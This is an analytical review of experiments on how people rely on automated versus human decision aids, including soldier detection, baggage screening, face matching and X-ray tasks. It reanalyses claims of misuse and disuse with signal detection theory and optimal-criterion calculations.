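Only 23% of the participants said they relied on themselves because they trusted the automated aid less, the reason one would expect from the schema. This reason was common enough to matter, but more students should have mentioned it if lost trust had been the main cause of disuse. However, people don't always know why they made a choice, and a student annoyed by the program's mistakes might still write about fairness.

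The most common reason students gave in the 2001 report for relying on themselves came from those whose aid had made about as many errors as they had. Of these, 71% correctly wrote that they would not earn more by relying on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues ask why these students still chose themselves, and suggest that self-reliance gave them an illusion of control. It may have, but when the pay is equal, even a slight preference is enough to decide the choice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the general point that where a person's judgement and an AI system's advice lead to similar payoffs, departures from the best level of reliance are a poor measure of the quality of the decision. These students' choices show which option people prefer when the payoffs are equal, and are not disuse of the aid.

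### Experiments with the advice first

A companion study by Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck, Dawe and Anderson, *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, pointed to the opposite conclusion. Students viewed similar slides but saw the contrast detector's verdict before they answered. The researchers randomly assigned each student an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time and gave students information about its reliability early on.

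The researchers measured misuse as the students' error rate on slides where the aid was wrong, and disuse as their error rate on slides where it was right. The rates were .27 for misuse and .13 for disuse. The researchers concluded that students were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it, whatever its reliability.

These error rates are one minus the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of hits against false alarms, rather than simple percentages of wrong answers. Students also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers used these ratings to work out how well students separated slides with and without a soldier at every possible criterion. The area under the curve is the usual summary of this ability. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen slide with a soldier draws a stronger "present" response than a randomly chosen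 slide without one. So on slides where the aid was wrong, students would have put such a pair in the wrong order about 27% of the time.

Dzindolet and colleagues took the contrast with the coupon experiments as indirect evidence for automation bias. But in the companion study, students received the advice after seeing the photograph and before answering, so it could not replace looking. They could use it as a substitute for thinking about what they had seen, or look less carefully because they knew help was coming. Either would be a weaker shortcut than a baggage screener has when reading the machine's verdict before looking at the bag.

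### Why the error rates do not show misuse

Anyone who gives an aid's advice some weight will make more errors when it is wrong than when it is right. Someone who ignored the aid would have the same error rate in both cases, as long as the aid was not wrong more often on the harder slides. The difference between .27 and .13 is therefore evidence that students used the advice, but it can't show that they used it too much.

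The best possible use of an aid shows the same pattern. After the aid reports a soldier, a sensible operator demands less evidence before agreeing, and after it reports none, the operator demands more. If half of the slides contain a soldier, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, signal detection theory gives the ideal size of this shift in the criterion:

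shift = ln(r / (1 − r)) / d'

Here r is the aid's reliability, d' is the operator's own sensitivity, and the shift is measured in standard deviations of the operator's impressions. For an operator who is right 80% of the time alone, d' is about 1.68. With a 75% reliable aid, r / (1 − r) is 3, whose natural logarithm is about 1.10, so the ideal shift is about 0.65. The table gives the resulting error rates for this operator with each of the three aids.

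| What the operator does | Errors when the aid is right | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Makes ideal use of a 60% aid | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Makes ideal use of a 75% aid | 7% | 43% | 16% |
| Makes ideal use of a 90% aid | 2% | 68% | 8% |

An operator who uses the 60% aid perfectly has almost the same two error rates that the researchers interpreted as misuse. With the best aid, the 90% one, an ideal operator errs on most of the slides the aid gets wrong, yet makes fewer errors overall than the operator or the aid would alone. By the companion study's measure, this operator would show the most misuse.

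The calculation suggests the opposite of the original conclusion. If the three groups were of similar size, their aids were right about 75% of the time on average, but the students' error rates imply that they gave the advice about as much weight as they should give an aid that is right 60% of the time. This comparison treats the published rates as ordinary error rates, but starting from the areas under the curve gives an even smaller weight. And if the program's errors did fall on slides that students also found hard, part of the difference between .27 and .13 had nothing to do with the advice. The figures are too indirect to establish disuse, but they fit disuse better than misuse.

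A rough count of gains and losses leads to a similar view. Suppose students would have made errors at a rate of .20 without help, midway between the two reported rates. Wrong advice then added about seven errors per hundred slides on which it appeared, and right advice removed about seven. Over 200 slides, an aid that is right 75% of the time gives right advice on 150 and wrong advice on 50, so it would have saved the student about ten or eleven errors and caused three or four. The rate of .20 is an assumption, and measuring the real one would have required a group that judged the slides without advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers skip misuse and disuse and ask whether people with an AI system do better than people alone.

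Dzindolet and colleagues found no sign that students relied more on the more reliable aids, and this finding deserves more attention than the two averages. An ideal operator gives more weight to better advice, so its error rate on wrong advice in the table rises from 27% to 68% as the aid improves. The students' failure to adjust is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, and it could mean that they overused the 60% aid, underused the 90% aid, or both. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that students might have told the aids apart if they had received feedback after every trial instead of information near the start.

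Research on AI advice has had the same difficulty measuring misuse. Guo and colleagues describe studies in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that people should have followed the system more. Yet when researchers counted acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, this was the largest source of lost accuracy. They could therefore diagnose both too little and too much reliance from the same results.

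In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated face recognition system. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to endorse its mistakes, which looked like misuse. They also gained more accuracy from its help, although on average they still did worse than the system alone. If they had trusted it less, they would have accepted fewer of its errors but probably missed out on an even larger number of its correct answers.

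One remedy is to collect an answer both before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues that counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. This excludes slides that the operator would have got wrong anyway, which the companion study's misuse rate included. But the scheme still can't show whether an operator relied too much overall, because following a very good aid will sometimes lead them to give up a correct answer.

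Guo and colleagues deal with that by comparing the operator with a rational decision maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI system's answer when it differs from the person's own. Operators over-rely if they do this more often than the rational decision maker would, and under-rely if they do it less often. Guo and colleagues also separate two kinds of lost reward. *Reliance loss* comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, while *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A student who switched to the aid's answer in the right share of disagreements, but chose those disagreements at random, would have no reliance loss but considerable discrimination loss.

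### Timing and the change of measure

Reliance in this sense can't be calculated from the coupon experiments, because students gave a first answer on every slide but never had the chance to revise it. Their single choice at the end was, in effect, whether to follow the aid in every disagreement or in none.

The choice does correspond to what Guo and colleagues call the *rational baseline*, the best score someone can get by always taking one source's answers without looking at individual cases. Students who rejected a better aid fell below it. The operator in the table is 80% correct alone. With a 90% aid, the baseline is 90% and perfect combination would give 92%, so choosing the better source brings most of the available gain when the aid is much better than the operator. With a 75% aid, the baseline is the operator's own 80%, and the coupon choice would miss the four points that a careful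 user could gain from the advice.

An operator could appear to both misuse and disuse the aid without any change of attitude, because the companion study measured errors on slides and the coupon experiments measured choices about pay. For example, a student might give the aid's verdict moderate weight as one more clue when judging slides, but prefer to earn a reward by their own work. This student would make more errors when the aid was wrong than when it was right, which counts as misuse in the companion study, and would turn down the aid at the end, which counts as disuse in the coupon experiments.

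When the aid was at least as good as the student, the choice about pay was also biased towards finding disuse, because choosing the aid couldn't be misuse. The conditions that produced the rates of 67% and 81% could therefore reveal only disuse. The error measure was biased towards finding misuse, since any attention to the advice counted towards it.

Dzindolet and colleagues recognised that they were comparing results from two studies, and asked how strong the tendency towards disuse must be to counteract automation bias. Their data can't answer this, because a percentage of students can't be subtracted from a difference in error rates. To find out why the results differed, an experimenter would need to vary only when students see the advice, have all of them give a final answer on each slide, and offer them all the coupon choice at the end. If timing explains the difference, students who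 see the advice first should follow it more on the slides. If the kind of measure explains it, both groups should use the advice on the slides and refuse the aid at the end.

Evidence from a very different task suggests that timing has some effect by itself. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how AI summaries of product reviews affect people's opinions of the products. The summaries had the most influence when people saw them before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, a summary often didn't change their opinions at all. The study measured the same kind of opinion in both orders, so it avoided the change of measure that complicates the soldier studies. But a shopper can start from a summary and adjust their opinion, whereas someone who has just glimpsed a hillside has to say "present" or "absent". Negative summaries also had more influence, a pattern with no obvious counterpart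 in soldier detection.

### Students, brief displays and a single choice

Students are adequate participants for some of these questions. Randomly assigning them an aid labeled a "contrast detector" or a "previous participant" can show whether the label affects their expectations, and students can presumably hold stereotypes about machines just as soldiers can. But they can't show how someone with years of practice would compare themselves with an aid, because an experienced observer may have a more accurate idea of their own ability, or more pride in it.

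The groups were also fairly small. The three experiments had nearly 275 participants in total, or about 90 each, and the researchers divided them further by aid and by feedback. If the 81% came from a group of 27, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 92%. The conclusion that most students chose themselves would still hold, but the interval also contains the 67% found by Moes and colleagues and the 83% found by Beck and colleagues, so it would be unwise to try to explain the differences between the three rates.

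Students saw each photograph for three-quarters of a second, which kept the task difficult and gave everyone the same view. It also prevented them from checking the advice. The photograph had gone, and the word "present" didn't indicate where the soldier was supposed to be, so students could only compare the verdict with their fading memory of the image. A radiologist, by contrast, can look again at an area that a program has marked on an X-ray and perhaps see why the program marked it. The results therefore apply best to aids that give just a verdict on evidence the operator can't revisit, such as a brief sighting in the field.

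The stakes were far lower than in a real sighting. The researchers always paid 50 cents for a correct decision. They acknowledged this limitation and called for experiments in more combat-like conditions, or at least with different consequences for success and failure. A student who gives up an average gain of 50 cents for the satisfaction of earning their lunch themselves may behave quite differently when an error could kill someone.

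Students also made the single choice after giving their own answers on 200 slides, so they were choosing whose past answers would represent them. Someone starting a new session might let the aid judge the next 200 slides without feeling that they were throwing away work already done.

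## Later experiments comparing human and automated advice

Like the pump and soldier experiments, most later comparisons of human and automated advice keep the advice the same and vary only what participants are told about its source. If the experimenters assign participants to groups at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from what people believe about the source.

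### What a source label isolates

People and programs differ in accuracy, the cases they get wrong, and the speed and wording of their advice. An operator who follows a colleague more often than a program may just be following whichever is right more often. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by giving identical advice and changing only whether they label it as coming from a person or a program.

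Some experimenters give each participant both labels in turn. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), participants decided whether images showed a broken bone. A line above each image read, for example, "AI: Fractured" or "Other participants: Fractured", and participants pressed one of two keys to agree or disagree. The source stayed the same for a block of trials and then changed. This design requires fewer participants because it cancels out differences in how readily each person takes advice, but it also makes it easier for participants to guess what the experimenters are comparing and answer accordingly.

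The main weakness of the method is that participants may not believe the label. Someone doing a ten-minute task online may doubt that an experienced colleague assessed every scan. Suppose people trust a human aid 15 points more than a program, but a third of those given the human label suspect that the aid is a program. The experimenters will then measure a difference of only 10 points. Attention checks are little help, because people can remember the label without believing it. Disbelief tends to make the groups more alike, so it is a bigger problem for a study that finds no difference between sources than for one that finds a difference.

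The label given to an aid can also suggest how expert it is. Researchers call the expertise attributed to an aid its pedigree. It is hard to introduce a human adviser without suggesting some level of skill, and an experienced colleague has a much better pedigree than a previous participant. Automated aids also vary in pedigree. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025) compared people's first impressions of aids based on machine learning and aids based on the pooled judgements of a crowd, and also varied how much data the aids used.

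### Reputation and record in baggage screening

In an experiment published in 2007, Madhavan and Wiegmann varied the source, pedigree and reliability of advice. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) reports that participants completed 200 trials of a simulated luggage-screening task, in which they had to stop bags containing contraband. Their adviser was supposedly a person or a program, and an expert or a novice. The advice was right either 70% or 90% of the time.

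Participants trusted experts more than novices. When the automated aids were 70% reliable, participants at first also followed the "expert" program more than the equally reliable "novice" one. This difference faded as they learned how accurate the programs were, and by the end they followed the "novice" more. They also judged the "expert" program to be more reliable than the "novice" when both were right 90% of the time, but less reliable when both were right 70% of the time.

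The label seems to have set the standard by which people judged the aid's record. Over 200 trials, a 90% reliable aid makes about 20 errors and a 70% reliable one about 60. Sixty errors are a poor record for an expert, but perhaps not for a novice. A human expert who is wrong three times in ten should disappoint people too, so this disappointment is not specific to machines.

Testing the perfect automation schema therefore requires comparing expert programs with expert people. Madhavan's doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision* (2005), reports such a comparison in a luggage-screening task. Participants relied more on "novice" programs than on "novice" people. But after the "expert" programs made errors, participants' reliance on them dropped significantly relative to their reliance on "expert" people.

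That drop supports the schema's prediction that errors count against a machine more than against a person. However, it occurred with machines that the experimenters had presented as experts, while the schema is supposed to apply to machines in general. This may be because the word "novice" led participants to expect mistakes from the other programs. Throughout, participants reported more trust in automation than in people, even when errors had made them less willing to follow the expert program.

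The expert's advantage faded, which also suggests that labels matter most at the start. Spain describes a similar result from Mayer (2008), who gave people high or low expectations of an automated warehouse-management system. Those with high expectations depended on it more in the first session, but the difference disappeared by the end of the experiment. Experiments with only ten or twelve trials may therefore exaggerate how much labels matter to operators who use an aid every day.

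Pedigree can also affect which errors operators make. In Spain's experiment, 115 people searched simulated radar images for hidden military targets with advice from an "expert" or "novice" program. They made more false alarms with the "expert" program. The program's pedigree and stated confidence influenced trust and reliance most when the images were poor and operators had the least evidence of their own.

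### Face matching: a change of criterion

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that labels reading "same" or "different" changed how accurately people matched faces, and suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, the labels should reduce sensitivity. They might instead shift only the criterion, which here is how much similarity people require before deciding that two faces belong to the same person.

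To distinguish these explanations, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave a paper survey to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group received no advice. In the other two, each page showed either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one, presented as the decision of a human or a computer that had already reviewed the pair. The researchers excluded 33 volunteers who misjudged easy pairs of celebrity faces, which left 343.

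In the table, a matching pair counts as the target. The figures for the two kinds of advice combine the human and computer groups.

| Advice | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers told the faces apart about equally well with or without advice, but they required less similarity to answer "same" when the advice was "same person". The confidence intervals for the three sensitivities overlap, while those for the criterion under the two kinds of advice do not. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on the rating scale, which was true around the middle of the scale, but on average ratings moved by only 0.39 of a step.

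The advice was right about half of the time overall, because for each pair of faces, half of the volunteers in each advice group saw "same person" and the other half saw "different people". The ideal response was therefore to ignore the advice, without shifting the criterion. By the formula used earlier for the soldier study, the shift the volunteers made would have been ideal if the advice had been right about 54% of the time. They treated the advice as a weak hint, which was reasonable because they did not know how accurate it was.

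Before the task, the researchers asked each volunteer one question about trust. Among those who would receive the computer's decisions, 56% said they trusted a computer to identify a person and 8% said they did not. Among those who would receive a human's decisions, a similar share (53%) said they trusted a human to do so, but more (18%) said they did not.

This distrust did not appear to reduce the human's influence. Compared with "different people", the advice "same person" raised hits by 5.8 percentage points and false alarms by 8.7 when it came from the computer, and by 5.2 and 8.3 points when it came from the human. But the published test statistics imply a margin of error of almost nine points for the difference between the sources, about as large as the whole effect of the advice, so the experiment could have missed a considerable difference in their influence.

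Howard and colleagues found that people can express more distrust of one source without clearly giving its advice less weight. They did not tell volunteers which advice was wrong, so their results cannot show whether people forgive errors by humans and computers equally.

### More trust in an experienced colleague

In 2022, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey examined forgiveness of errors in three experiments. Participants worked online through ten cases with advice from an AI system based on neural networks, an established decision support system that followed a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague. The researchers told everyone that their aid was more than 90% reliable. Half of the participants received only correct recommendations, while the rest received one that was obviously wrong, on the seventh case.

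The first experiment was about loan applications, so it was not a detection task. In the second, participants estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant. In the third, a similar visual task, they estimated the share of reactive particles in a chemical container. After excluding some participants, the researchers analysed data from 281, 268 and 274 people, respectively. The table gives their average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

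| Task | Experienced colleague | AI system | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical containers | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

Participants trusted the colleague more than either technical system in all three tasks. They did not trust the AI system significantly more or less than the older technology, although the researchers had expected it to seem more expert. Some participants may have doubted that the colleague existed, but such doubts would probably have made the differences smaller.

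Participants may have trusted the colleague more without thinking the colleague was more accurate. In the loan task, the source of the advice did not significantly affect how reliable participants thought it was or how far their decisions departed from it. On a seven-point scale of how far their aid took responsibility for its actions, participants in the X-ray experiment gave the colleague 5.07, the AI system 2.68 and the decision support system 2.99. They may have given the colleague a higher trust rating partly because a person can answer for a mistake. If so, the trust rating would be a poor guide to whose advice they would follow.

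The researchers also asked whether participants would want their own case judged only by such an aid. In the loan experiment, average willingness was 3.68 out of 7 for the AI system, 3.93 for the decision support system and 2.79 for a human. Participants also preferred technical systems in the other two experiments, although the AI system was no more popular than the human for X-rays. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey suggest that people value the consistency and impartiality of machines when they themselves are being judged. But every average was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants were reluctant to be judged by any single source.

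After the obvious error, participants thought their aid was less reliable, and in the two visual tasks they also trusted it less. The researchers found no sign that people forgave the colleague more readily than the technical systems. Spain cites Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), who found that people lost more trust in automation when it made errors on tasks they find easy than on difficult ones. An obvious mistake should therefore have been likely to reveal any effect of the perfect automation schema.

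How strongly this counts against the schema depends on how large a difference the experiments could detect. Judging from the published statistics, trust ratings in the X-ray experiment had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With about 45 people in each group, the margin of error was about 12 points for the difference between the loss of trust in the colleague and in the AI system. Pooling the three experiments would reduce it to about seven. In the earlier invented example, trust in the machine fell 15 points more than trust in the human after the first error when people held their high opinion of the machine loosely, but only about one point more when they held both opinions equally firmly. The experiments would probably have detected a 15-point difference but not a one-point difference.

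The researchers removed participants who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. In the X-ray experiment, this removed 32 of the roughly 150 people who received the wrong recommendation. Some of them were probably among the most trusting participants, and no one in the group with perfect advice could be removed for this reason. The analysis may therefore exaggerate how much an error reduces trust. If the removals were uneven across the three sources, they could also distort the comparison of how forgiving participants were of each source.

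### Experts, machines and novices

The colleague in these experiments was experienced, while the human aid in the soldier experiments was another student. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested whether this difference could explain the conflicting results. In another online task with simulated X-rays, they described the aid as an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. All participants received perfect advice at first, then advice with errors, then perfect advice again.

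Participants trusted the human expert most, then the AI system, then the human novice, and ranked their reliability in the same order. Trust and reliance fell when the aid made errors and recovered when its advice became perfect again. People were about equally forgiving of all three aids. Each participant experienced all three periods, so the researchers could measure each person's loss of trust directly rather than comparing different people, as in the 2022 experiments.

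The ranking fits the forecasts in the soldier experiments, where students also ranked a machine above a person with no special skill. People in both sets of experiments may have been estimating how good each source would be at the task, as the idea of perceived utility suggests, rather than favoring people or machines in general.

In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase for a pattern in which trust in AI stays below trust in human experts, while both fall and recover similarly around a failure. Because the definition depends on the comparison with experts, the pattern alone does not show a bias against machines. Someone may reasonably trust a machine less than an expert and more than a novice.

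An aid's pedigree does not explain all of the results. In Madhavan's study, trust was always higher in automation than in people, even though some of the people were supposedly experts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* also reports that physicians reading chest X-rays rated advice from an AI algorithm above a human expert's. The studies differed in their tasks, participants, dates and descriptions of the aids, any of which could have changed whether people or automation ranked higher.

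Pedigree also explains the students' forecasts better than their coupon choices. A low opinion of human novices can explain why the students expected more from the program, but not why they were then more likely to neglect it. The later X-ray experiments do not support the schema's explanation for that reversal, and Madhavan's study supports it only for programs labeled "expert".

The later experiments do not directly contradict the coupon results, however, because participants rated their aid or used its advice case by case and did not stake a reward on it. Repeating the coupon experiment with an expert human, a novice human and a program would show whether the original reversal depended on the human's pedigree. None of the later experiments separately tested the schema's other component, all-or-none thinking.

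The researchers' statements about reliability may also explain why the schema did not appear in 2022. People who have heard that an aid is "more than 90% reliable" have less need to rely on stereotypes about machines, and one error in ten cases is roughly what they expect. The students who made the soldier forecasts had no such figure, much like an operator whose employer introduces a program without giving its error rate.

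### One's own judgement against either source

People's preference for their own judgement may matter more than whether the advice comes from a human or a machine. In Howard and colleagues' survey, 73% of the volunteers asked about themselves trusted their own ability to identify a person, a far larger share than trusted a computer or another human.

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants often relied on neither. Among those who did rely on advice, people who liked the automation more than the human relied on it relatively more in the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to which source they relied on.

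In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants made a perceptual judgement and could revise it after advice from another person or a computer algorithm. The advice contradicted their first answer on 36% of trials, and they switched on about 30% of those, counting both sources together. They switched more often when their first answer was wrong or the judgement was difficult, so they had some ability to tell when they needed help.

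Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, measured how much weight people gave to each source of information. Participants made diagnoses from symptoms, which is not a perceptual task like judging images. In the first of two studies, 60 people without a background in computer science acted as assistant physicians. For each of 52 fictional patients, they learned one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three human or AI clinicians, then chose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The researchers told them that the symptom and each clinician indicated the right disease two-thirds of the time.

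Probability theory gives a standard for combining such evidence. If both diseases are equally likely at first, a piece of evidence that is right with probability r changes the natural logarithm of the odds by:

weight × ln(r / (1 − r))

The change favours whichever disease the evidence points to, and the correct weight is 1. From people's stated confidence, Zhong and colleagues estimated weights of 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice. On average, people weighted human advice correctly, gave AI advice slightly too little weight and relied too heavily on the symptom. The difference in weight between the symptom and human advice was about three times the difference between human and AI advice.

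In practice, the second gap means that the source of the advice made a small difference. Suppose that the symptom and a human clinician point to appendicitis while an AI clinician points to diverticulitis. The two clinicians' diagnoses should cancel out, leaving a two-thirds chance of appendicitis. Setting aside a slight general preference for appendicitis, the estimated weights imply that people would put the chance at about 74%, or about 71% if the human and AI clinicians swapped diagnoses.

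Zhong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. *Informational influence* is the extent to which people respond to the evidence that advice provides. They found no significant difference here between human and AI advice, though their test could rule out only a large one. *Normative influence* is any extra weight people give to one of two equally accurate sources, which the researchers attribute to the social pull of other people. But participants may also have given AI advice less weight because they doubted that the AI clinicians were as accurate as the instructions stated, or assumed that several AI clinicians would share the same errors. Giving it less weight for either reason would be reasonable and would not be a social effect.

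In the second study, 50 people judged 72 cases with advice from clinicians whose accuracy ranged from about 55% to 99%. The clinicians were either three humans and one AI or three AIs and one human, and a bar chart showed each one's accuracy alongside every case. The preference for human advice disappeared, and participants gave both human and AI advice a weight of about 0.30. They followed the group of three about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the single clinician, whether the group was human or AI. When the group was less accurate, they followed it about 32% of the time if it was human and 31% if it was AI.

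One interpretation is that people stop caring about the source when they can see how accurate it is. That would fit the results of Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, who stated the same reliability for every source once, at the start, and still found more trust in the colleague. However, participants in Zhong and colleagues' second study also used all the information much less effectively. They chose the more likely disease in 68% of cases both when its probability was 56% and when it was 99%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that combining majorities with varying accuracies may have overloaded them. If AI advice had again received 13% less weight than human advice, the gap would have been only about 0.04, which would be hard to detect with 50 people. The human advantage may therefore have shrunk because all advice received less weight, rather than because people judged the sources more fairly.

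The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study and task | Human aid's pedigree | Did participants see errors? | Source rated higher | Source followed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002: soldiers in photographs | Previous participant | They saw disagreements, and some learned the error totals | Program | Human, in the sense that students neglected the program more when choosing whose answers would earn coupons |
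| Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007, and Madhavan: luggage screening | Expert or novice | Yes | Program | Program among novices; after errors, reliance on the expert program fell relative to the expert human |
| Howard and colleagues: face matching | Unspecified person | No | Similar trust, but more distrust of the human | No clear difference |
| Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022: loans, X-rays and chemical containers | Experienced colleague | Half saw one obvious error | Human | No difference in the loan task |
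| Rieger and colleagues, 2023: X-rays | Expert or novice | Yes, followed by a period without errors | Expert human, then AI, then novice human | Reliance fell after errors and then recovered |
| Zhong and colleagues, first study: diagnosis from symptoms | Clinician with the same stated accuracy as the AI | No | Not measured | Human, slightly |
| Zhong and colleagues, second study: diagnosis from symptoms | Clinician with a stated accuracy that varied | No | Not measured | No difference |

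## How close aided people come to the statistical optimum

People can follow a colleague's advice more readily than a program's and still make too little use of both. Most comparisons of human and automated advice can't show this because they only compare the two sources with each other. To detect it, researchers calculate how an ideal operator would use the advice and measure how far real operators fall short.

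### One criterion for each verdict

The usual calculation uses the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. In this model, the operator applies one criterion when the aid's verdict is "present" and a stricter one when it is "absent".

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, fixes where the two criteria should lie. Let x be the strength of the operator's impression, counted in standard deviations from the point midway between the average impressions with and without a target. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an impression of strength x multiplies the odds of a target by e^(d'x), where d' is the operator's own sensitivity. A verdict of "present" multiplies them by the aid's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, H/F. As long as the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the two effects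 simply combine:

odds of a target = odds beforehand × (H/F) × e^(d'x)

If both kinds of error are equally serious, the operator should answer "present" when these odds are above 1. Solving for x gives the first criterion below. Replacing H/F with (1 − H)/(1 − F), the ratio for a verdict of "absent", gives the second.

criterion after "present" = −[ln(odds beforehand) + ln(H/F)] / d'

criterion after "absent" = −[ln(odds beforehand) + ln((1 − H)/(1 − F))] / d'

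If half of the trials contain a target and the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of trial, H equals its reliability r and F equals 1 − r. The criteria then lie ln(r/(1 − r))/d' on either side of the midpoint, which is the shift used earlier for the soldier study. The optimal shift increases with the aid's reliability and decreases with the operator's sensitivity, d'.

### A machine that is right 93% of the time and a person who is right 77%

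In the soldier experiments, students forecast that the program would be right about 93% of the time and the previous participant about 77%. Suppose an operator working alone is also right 77% of the time. Since z(0.77) is 0.739, the operator's d' is twice that, or about 1.48.

For the machine, ln(0.93/0.07) is 2.59, and dividing by 1.48 gives a shift of 1.75. After a verdict of "present", the operator should agree unless the impression lies more than 1.75 standard deviations on the "absent" side of the midpoint. If there is a soldier, impressions average 0.74 above the midpoint, which is 2.49 above the criterion, so the operator would agree 99.4% of the time. If there is no soldier, impressions average 0.74 below the midpoint, and the operator would reject the machine's mistake only 15.6% of the time. The operator's accuracy would be 0.93 × 0.994 + 0.07 × 0.156, or about 93.5%. The same steps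 give the figures for the person.

| | Machine (93% correct) | Person (77% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal shift in the criterion | 1.75 | 0.82 |
| Correct verdicts that the operator accepts | 99.4% | 94.0% |
| Wrong verdicts that the operator overrules | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Trials on which the operator overrules the aid | 1.7% | 15.4% |
| Correct decisions with ideal use | 93.5% | 83.2% |
| d' with ideal use | 3.03 | 1.92 |

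Over 200 slides, the ideal operator would overrule the machine about three times and the person about 31 times. This difference follows from the two reliabilities alone, though an observer might mistake it for blind faith in machines. Ideal use of the machine is only half a point better than never overruling it, so an operator this much weaker than the machine can add almost nothing.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a quick approximation for the best d' that an operator can reach with a yes-or-no aid:

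best aided d' ≈ √(d'operator² + d'aid² − 0.3 × d'operator × d'aid)

The formula gives 1.93 with the person and 3.10 with the machine, close to the exact values in the table. The figure for the machine is a little high, partly because the formula assumes that designers have set the aid's criterion to suit the pair. Without its last term, the formula gives the best possible result with an aid that passes on the full strength of its evidence.

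Meyer and Kuchar found that combining an operator with an aid improves detection most when the two are about equally good. Two detectors that each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, whereas adding an operator with a d' of 1 to an aid with a d' of 2 raises the combined d' only to 2.06. Gains in real settings are probably smaller, because the operator and aid often examine the same evidence and so make some of the same mistakes.

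### What people achieve

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 people, who judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before each image. The experimenters told participants this figure and, after every trial, whether their own answer had been correct. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid, less than the 93% they would have achieved by always copying it.

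The researchers compared these results with seven rules for combining two judgements. They used each participant's unaided d' to predict how well that person would do under each rule. A positive number in the table means participants did worse than predicted.

| Rule | How it combines the judgements | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the strength of both sides' evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
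| Uniform weighting | Averages the strength of the evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Shifts the operator's criterion by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if both do | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always takes the answer of whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Takes the aid's side in 93% of disagreements, to match its reliability | +0.11 |
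| Coin flip | Takes the aid's side in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 on average, less than half of the 1.23 that ideal criteria would have added. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, which the first two rules need. Participants gained no more from the aid in those experiments than in the one where it gave only a verdict. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference.

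Probability matching predicted sensitivity closest to that of participants, but they were probably not using this strategy. Someone using it would side with the aid in 93% of disagreements and so have very different criteria after the aid's two verdicts, whereas participants' criteria were much closer together. Bartlett and McCarley also fitted more flexible models, and two did about equally well. In one, participants shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In the other, each person sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are of their own judgment. The second model fitted best when those shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across people, as though people had no common tendency, which the researchers thought unlikely. A better way to test the models would be to check whether people overrule the aid mainly when their own impression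 is strong, as they should if they are shifting a criterion.

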